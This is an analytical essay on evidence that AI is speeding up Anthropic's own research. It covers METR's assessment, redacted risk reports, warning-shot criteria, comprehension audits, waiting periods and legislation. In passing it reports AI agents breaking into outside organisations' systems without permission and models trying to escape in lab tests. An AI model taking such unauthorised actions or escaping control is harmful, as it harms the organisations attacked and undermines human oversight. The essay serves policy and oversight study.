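Anthropic publishes risk reports on the dangers it sees in its models and how it contains them. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR pointed out that the argument relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how employees used the model.

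In May METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It found that the survey had too few participants and that the answer options were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in such a small survey. METR recommended a larger survey and asked for other evidence that might give earlier warning than staff opinion.

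METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in any important field. That evidence is a good reason to stop worrying about a weak model some months after its release. It would not have helped with a model that could speed up research dramatically, because waiting months for it would have used up much of the warning time.

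### Just below 2x in August

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages and assessed the company's models as of 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, and its best task-based tests had become too easy. The main finding, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

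METR read a private version of the report that was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

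Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97x was below 2x, but no measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was true of that estimate but misled readers about how close the company was to 2x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

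METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by that date. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

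Anthropic's August position is harder to defend because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Its central estimate was just below 2x and stronger models were on the way, so it needed some reason to think the figure would stay below 2x. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, but that is not a very strong reason given how uncertain the estimate was.

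Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. METR became involved through a separate arrangement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started that arrangement earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

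### The autumn system cards

Anthropic published further estimates in the system cards for new models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimated speed-up as at least 1.5x for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7x for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models.

"At least 1.5x" is consistent with a private estimate just below 2x, but it sounds much less alarming. Someone who read only the public documents would have seen "less than 2x" in August and "at least 1.5x" in September, and might reasonably have guessed a figure near the middle of that range. According to Mowshowitz, adding newer internal models raised the 1.7x estimate to METR's 1.9x.

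### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study yet of whether AI is speeding up a company's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

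The team saw test scores for unreleased models and historical data on training efficiency. It also saw how much computing power went into training in many areas, how many people worked at Anthropic, and which employees the company credited with which advances. Other records covered the amount of code written, the cost of running AI agents, staff surveys by team, and examples of research that AI had done autonomously. METR interviewed about fifteen key employees on subjects agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

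Two Anthropic employees met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and commented on its work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have understood the records without such help, but METR therefore learned how to interpret the evidence partly from the company it was assessing. This is a milder form of what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA.

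METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends heavily on computing power, so it doesn't appear to have been seeking a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

After seeing the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and some disagreement remained within the team. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

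| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI since October 2025 | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

Anthropic's progress was 1.9x as fast, so it made nearly two years' worth in one year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

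The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is slightly wider than the 1.6x to 2.4x from the earlier worked example with a year of data, so it is about as precise as anyone could expect. If the method is sound, a real acceleration is very likely, but the interval doesn't establish a doubling. If we treat it as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2x. The choice of method matters even more, because 1.1x would mean hardly any acceleration.

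The evidence for a steeper trend also depends on internal scores from three models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. They lie at the end of the trend line, where each point has the most influence on the slope. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. That fits Epoch's finding that the public record had risen in a straight line up to September.

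### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had been increasing its computing power for years, but steady growth in compute produces a straight line on an index like AECI. Only faster growth would have made the line steeper.

Causes other than AI explain the start of the acceleration better than its continuation. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

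METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, meaning the progress beyond the old pace. If progress is now 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9, and AI contributes 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI by itself makes progress about 1.6 times faster (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range, assuming that the share stays at 80%.

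| Overall pace | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.18x | 1.6x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

To cross Anthropic's threshold, progress must reach twice the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, as well as twice its fastest earlier pace. METR's central figures put the pace without AI at 1.18x, so Anthropic would need 2.36x, and it was at 1.9x. A strict reader could therefore accept everything METR found and still deny that Anthropic had *observed* the required doubling. The 80% figure is too rough to settle the question, but the calculation shows why the policy's comparison with expected progress matters.

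Employees gave a much higher figure in Slack polls, reporting a 12-fold productivity gain. That was double what staff had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The reported gain may still be consistent with METR's figure of a 1.6x effect on progress. On Ho and colleagues' estimates of how much algorithms and computing power contribute, a 1.6x effect means that algorithms are improving about 2.1 times as fast. Labour that is 12 times faster would achieve this if its weight in research were about 0.3, and labour that is six times faster would do so if the weight were about 0.4. Both weights are plausible, so the surveys can't show whether METR's figure is right.

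In interviews, employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by making advances on its own, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

### The search for bottlenecks

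A doubled pace would be much less worrying if a shortage of chips or data were about to stop the acceleration. METR looked for limits on algorithmic improvements, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, and no strong sign that research was yielding less for the same effort. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

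METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Another few weeks of data might have changed its view again, so the finding is uncertain in either direction. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public report, so readers cannot tell which ones came closest to mattering.

The lack of an obvious bottleneck encouraged forecasts of rapid progress. The day after METR's report appeared, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads and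 projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

These forecasts assume that the self-improvement loop now sustains itself, which is the claim that most needs proof. METR's finding is consistent with either an approaching intelligence explosion or a temporary speedup that ends when the remaining human tasks prove hard to automate.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", but METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely.

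METR agrees with critics that outsiders can't check the result, and acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another group with the same access might have reached a noticeably different number.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His second argument is strong for specific training methods but weaker for totals, such as the trend in each kind of efficiency, which would help readers judge the estimate without telling a competitor how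 to reproduce the speed-up. Some totals may still reveal too much, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic stood to gain from the finding that its research had doubled in speed. The company was about to hold what could be the largest public share offering ever, and the finding might appeal to investors. But it also contradicted the impression left by the company's August report and brought the company closer to obligations under its own policy. METR has a reputation to protect and relies on donations, though it also needs companies to keep giving it access. None of this shows that anyone skewed the result, but the redactions make it impossible to rule that out.

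### The share prospectus

According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus early in the week of METR's report that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. From her own reading of the assessment and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a new version of the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to have and on its overall rate of progress. However, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold.

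Both statements could be true, though they look contradictory, because the pace of progress describes the company rather than any single model. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast even if none of them could replace its researchers. But the difference makes the warning harder to use, since someone who read only the safety document for the latest Mythos model would have concluded that the threshold had not yet been reached. Oddly, the clearest public statement appeared in a prospectus for investors, although companies have good reason to be careful there because they can be liable under American law for misleading statements.

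Anthropic probably knew the findings of METR's report before the public version came out. The company had read the full draft to redact it, and had warned investors before publication. The order of events does not show how much METR's findings changed the company's mind.

McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks. He said it would cover the pace of progress, Anthropic's position on the threshold, and new safety and security measures. For the analysis to be of much use, Anthropic would have to state the baseline in numbers and explain what it expects of its next models, because the declaration depends on both.

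### The sceptics' case

According to Bot Mutiny, METR got 1.4x when it included models from all developers, compared with 1.9x for Anthropic alone, and offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the baseline too low and mean that some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

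METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. A developer that starts behind can improve quickly for a time by adopting methods that others already use. That would be a real acceleration for the company, but weak evidence that AI as a whole is accelerating. However, the comparison is uneven because METR had detailed access only to Anthropic. Competitors' best internal models, which METR could not examine, might show a similar acceleration. The gap between 1.4x and 1.9x is still the best reason in the public report to doubt a full doubling.

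Another doubt is that AECI is biased towards tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to such tasks and is less sure what the acceleration means for broader, vaguer work, such as designing evaluations, which models were still failing at later in November.

METR notes, however, that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the real-world effects of AI. Much of AI research is also well-specified work, such as making code run faster or adjusting a training method to raise a score. An acceleration limited to those tasks could still speed up the development of the next model, as long as people kept up with the remaining work. So this objection is stronger against predictions of rapid change across the economy than against the claim that Anthropic's research had sped up.

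Spending on computing power also makes it harder to tell how much progress comes from AI itself. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies have been using far more chips to run AI agents for their researchers. If Anthropic had rented ten times as many agents, the resulting progress could correctly be credited to both the spending and the AI. The distinction affects whether progress would continue, because a self-sustaining loop would keep going at constant spending, while one that depends on growing budgets would slow when budget growth slows. Neither the public report nor the threshold distinguishes these cases.

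Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. METR found the weak kind, since people at Anthropic still directed the research and AI mostly assisted them. The report was not evidence that Claude was designing its own successor. But a warning issued only after strong recursion appeared would leave very little time to respond. The disagreement is about whether weak recursion tends to become strong recursion, and a single year at one company is too little evidence to settle that.

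METR also gives reasons why it might have *underestimated* the acceleration. Some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently, and further automation could add to them before the benchmark trend reflects it. Given serious doubts in both directions, "about twice as fast" is a fair summary of METR's finding. Even a 1.4x acceleration would deserve attention, though it would be hard to call it a doubling.

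### Which of the five steps came late

The signal probably occurred, since nearly all the estimates show some acceleration and METR attributes most of it to AI. It was also recorded unusually well, because Anthropic had kept comparable scores for its internal models, including one from 2022 that it never released. METR therefore had an earlier trend to compare with the new one, much as Farman's group had at Halley.

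Interpreting the data took longer. Several causes were at work when the trend steepened around October 2025, so nobody could have attributed the change to AI with much confidence in the first few months. By mid-August 2026 Anthropic had a central estimate just below 2x, but the public learned only that the figure was less than 2x. The company declared that it had met the threshold almost three months later, and a lack of data explains little of that delay.

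If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, its declaration came nearly four months later. At a doubled pace, that is almost eight months of progress at the old rate. The declaration would then have been late by the company's own standard, but there was still time to act on it, because people still directed the research and METR considered the risk from the July models low.

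Whether it changed a decision is harder to establish. On 12 September, eight weeks before METR published anything about the acceleration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The public finding cannot have prompted his call, but the internal estimates may have.

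## Who can see a warning and what it would change

Anthropic estimated in August that its pace had almost doubled, and the public learned of the estimate nearly three months later. Most of the people who could respond to such a finding, including legislators, regulators and the heads of rival companies, work outside the company that makes it.

### What outsiders can learn

| Source | What it can reveal | Main limit |
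|---|---|---|
| Released models | How fast ability is rising | Omits internal models and the causes of progress |
| System cards | Test results and risk judgements for one model | The company picks the tests and the wording |
| Risk reports | The company's view of its models, including internal ones | Redactions, and months between reports |
| Securities filings | What the company thinks investors need to know | Only some companies file them, and they need not include the evidence |
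| Outside audits | Whether a company keeps to a standard | Depends on the standard and on what auditors may see |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records, unreleased models and staff accounts, as work proceeds | The company controls access and much of what gets published |

Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's help, but Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may well reduce misuse, but it also leaves the public with less data. Even with a new model every two months, an analyst needs about eight months to be reasonably sure that the pace of AI progress has doubled.

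Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Securities filings have become more useful since then, because a listed company has to report to investors regularly. But a company can state in a filing that research has sped up without giving the baseline or the data, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

Evaluators placed inside a company can see the most. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give an outside team permanent, "employee-like" access. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, such teams would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. A permanent team could watch a trend develop, whereas METR had to reconstruct one in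 eleven weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this access, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Besides the missing data on AI's own ideas, Sarma and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does or on the computing power used for AI-directed experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of these figures voluntarily, but they could stop at any time. A regulator comparing the two companies also would not know whether a difference in their figures came from the research itself or from how each company counted it.

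Governments have their own reason to want better data. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. The institute would then be evaluating one model while companies were already using a much better one.

### Internal use and the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is unusual in directly covering developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from that use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months, but the public cannot read these summaries.

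The law defines a catastrophic risk by its possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and not by the pace of research. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would have to tell the state only if it had assessed the acceleration as a source of such harm. The law also lets developers write their own frameworks. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". If so, a threshold in the voluntary policy may not bind the company in California.

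New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers modelled much of its final text on California's law, but they gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident rather than the 15 days California generally allows. Such deadlines are hard to apply to an acceleration in AI development because, unlike a break-in, it has no obvious date from which to count.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. It also exempts research and development on a model before the model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. A separate article requires that the people who oversee "high-risk" systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj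 and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the Act barely specifies how much understanding is enough. This requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and education but not AI research.

Federal rules in the United States have been even more limited. In February 2026 Dean Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the country was mostly trusting the companies, with no specific legal limits on what they do with systems produced by RSI. He still opposed setting standards then because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. According to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, a plan it called "reverse federalism". That would apply the state rules nationwide, but rules that define danger by its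 harms would still miss a change in the pace of AI development.

### Testing whether people still understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would examine researchers as well as their work. The risk is that people can approve what AI produces without knowing what is in it, long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to follow. Their paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. It also analyses leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown while people write fewer review comments per line.

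An auditor would pick one piece of research, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a completed experiment, and study it without telling the people responsible. She would call them to a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, at short enough notice that they could not catch up on work they had never understood. They would have to explain the work in person, and could use AI to find and display files but not to analyse anything or compose an answer.

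At least one person must be able to thoroughly answer any question about the design, how the code works and the decisions made along the way. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain at the deepest level why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can.

The auditor would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to halt every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. A research unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected systems. The rule on internal releases matters most for RSI, because a company could otherwise keep building on work nobody understood as long as it didn't sell the result.

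The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. These figures assume that failures are independent. Auditors could find a failure with fewer audits by concentrating on work that few people seem to have reviewed.

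However, finding one failure is much easier than tracking a trend. If four of 17 audits failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%, so the audits might not confirm even a large loss of understanding between two quarters. A team might also understand its work perfectly while research ran at three times its old pace, so the audits would complement measurements of pace but could not replace them. One advantage over most metrics proposed for AI companies is that a bad result has a fixed consequence. No frontier developer is known to have adopted the audits, which would need auditors with deep technical knowledge and access that evaluators are still struggling to get.

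### Why an adequate warning may never come

Better access would help only if people responded to what they saw. MIRI, which wants an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, doubts that any warning will bring an adequate response. It judges possible warning shots by eight criteria:

- **Likelihood.** The event actually happens.
- **Timeliness.** It happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
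- **Viscerality.** It makes a strong impression.
- **Suddenness.** It happens fast enough that people do not gradually get used to it.
- **Unexpectedness.** It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- **Attribution.** People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash.** It turns them against further AI development and does not create enthusiasm for more.
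- **Available response.** A workable policy already exists, with well-placed advocates.

MIRI left out the last of these when it assessed particular scenarios, because it depends little on the event itself. A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help would be visceral, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and governments might respond by investing in AI for medicine. Military uses would impress commanders, who would then want more. After a cyberattack on a power grid, companies could argue that only better AI can defend it. MIRI concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will produce an appropriate response, so people should act without waiting for one. It lists RSI itself among further warnings to study but does not assess it.

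The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People may then fix that system's faults and leave the larger danger alone. People also pay less attention to warning signs that repeat, so if models try to escape in laboratory tests this year and try somewhat harder next year, the second attempt will get little notice.

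Both arguments count a response as successful only if it is strong enough to stop superintelligence. MIRI would consider a warning that led to better security and a three-month delay a failure, while someone who thinks such measures can add up would consider it a modest success. MIRI leaves some room for this second view, since it allows that effective governance might come in many steps, with several warnings and imperfect policies. The criteria also describe what it takes to move the public. A company's board that has agreed on a threshold can act on a number it trusts without a sudden or visceral event.

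### Preparing the response first

If people may draw the wrong lesson from a warning, there is a strong case for deciding beforehand what it would mean. Thresholds are meant to do this. Preparation is most valuable when a warning is ambiguous, because the outcome then depends most on who already has a plan.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the invasion of Iraq as a precedent for how a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians wanted one. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and they used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. But the precedent also suggests that people with a plan may carry it out whether or not the event supports it. A plan for RSI should therefore specify what evidence would trigger or cancel it.

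AI companies' safety policies already contain some plans of this kind, called if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and then keeps improving. Karnofsky thinks that proper research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and that critics should judge a commitment less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open. This is a fair defence of most of Anthropic's changes to its research threshold, but a weaker defence of its decision to drop the entry-level threshold just as models approached it.

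Governments could prepare in a similar way. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want governments to set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would be less demanding than a halt because the company's staff and chips would keep working. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* directly urges heads of government to prepare now.

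Concrete thresholds may also be poor measures of danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents were sceptical about red lines, and one observed that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear. For example, a rule against running more than 50,000 agents at once would be easy to enforce, but it might stop harmless work and miss a dangerous model running in 1,000 copies.

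### What followed the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from more than one company got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks in August, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

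Legislators reacted too. On 4 September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing their work. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. The White House secured a voluntary accord with leading AI companies and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

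Khanna was answering Amodei, who had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The Indian Express reports that Amodei's view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Both developments contributed to this call for a slowdown, the best known so far, so it is impossible to say what either would have achieved alone.

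Much of the response to the incidents concerned security, which was reasonable. But an incident hotline is of little use for reporting that research has become twice as fast. A promise to keep agents inside their test environment also does little about such a speedup, because a perfectly contained agent can accelerate research just as much.

### What followed the acceleration findings

The responses to the acceleration came later and mostly from Anthropic. On 30 November, 25 days after METR's report, Amodei described them in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the delay it found and fixed more than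 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

When research moves at twice its old pace, a six-week delay loses about twelve weeks of progress at the old pace. Anthropic lost less than that because it continued smaller experiments. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. He did not say the delay was a response to the threshold, so the sequence of events suggests a connection but does not prove one.

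The same essay announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, with an exception for safety work. This is the only measure aimed directly at the feedback loop. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified government agency able to extend the wait. He compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep the chain reaction from running away.

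OpenAI responded a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Brockman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, even if it were perfectly aligned. They argued that something far beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. Unlike a waiting period, which only slows development, OpenAI's limits would cap how capable AI may become but let a company reach each limit as fast as it liked. UA.News notes that the statement includes no role for government and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules.

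The table applies MIRI's criteria to both of the year's warnings.

| Criterion | Agents entering outside systems | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Happened | Probably happened |
| Timeliness | Early | Early enough, after a delay in publication |
| Viscerality | Moderate, as nobody was physically hurt | Low |
| Suddenness | High | Low, as it built up over a year |
| Unexpectedness | High for most people | Low, as companies had predicted it |
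| Attribution | Clear | Probable, but with much of the evidence redacted |
| Backlash | Strong in Congress | Mixed |
| Available response | Pause training and improve security | Waiting periods and thresholds, still mostly proposals |

MIRI's criteria fit the responses to the two warnings fairly well. The break-ins meet more of the criteria and drew the wider response, though neither warning led to anything like the halt that MIRI wants. The criteria are less helpful in explaining why Anthropic acted on a gradual acceleration that hurt nobody. Anthropic had defined the acceleration as a danger years in advance and had let outsiders in to measure it. This preparation seems to have partly made up for the criteria that the acceleration didn't meet.

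### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

While a company waits, it continues its research with the older model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a company that waits W days loses (g − 1) × W days of progress at the old pace.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of waiting 14 days | Cost of waiting 60 days | Cost of waiting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
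| 2x | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 5x | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days |

The rule therefore restrains a company only a little when its new model is a modest improvement, and much more when the improvement is large. A fixed cap on computing power restrains the company equally in both cases.

A wait also limits how many generations of models a company can build in a year, each with the help of the one before. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait after each model would allow at most four. If each generation doubled software efficiency, four would make a 16-fold gain. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations, but training would be too slow to reach that number, so the wait would set no practical limit. The longer wait also leaves time for an outside assessment. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment at Anthropic, which would fit within 90 days but not 14.

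Companies could weaken the rule without breaking it. Amodei's proposal covers models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, so a developer might train a series of models that each improve slightly too little to qualify. Training can also continue for months in small steps, so it is hard to say when a new model exists. The exception for safety work is sensible but broad, since a better method for supervising models often makes them more useful too. An agency enforcing the wait would need to see what each model does inside the company, and no current law gives it that access.

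### Objections from both sides

Many critics thought the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the waiting periods "too fast" and argued that progress could still accelerate dramatically and come dangerously close to full RSI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The table supports his criticism of the 14-day version. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model may do in future. Companies might then continue dangerously with official approval. This objection is more serious for Amodei's capability thresholds than for his waiting period, which gains time even if the tests are poor.

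Other critics worry about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would let officials shut down a frontier model but doesn't explain who would control those officials. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from newcomers. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan. Amodei says the law would apply only to frontier developers, which should spare small companies at first but could still discourage them from growing.

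The suspicion that Anthropic uses safety to hold back competitors predates the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI looks instead at the legislation Anthropic supports, which is a better test. He agrees with much of the essay but says the one federal bill Anthropic has backed did none of the sensible things the essay proposes. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic could answer Bullock by supporting a bill that contains the waiting period.

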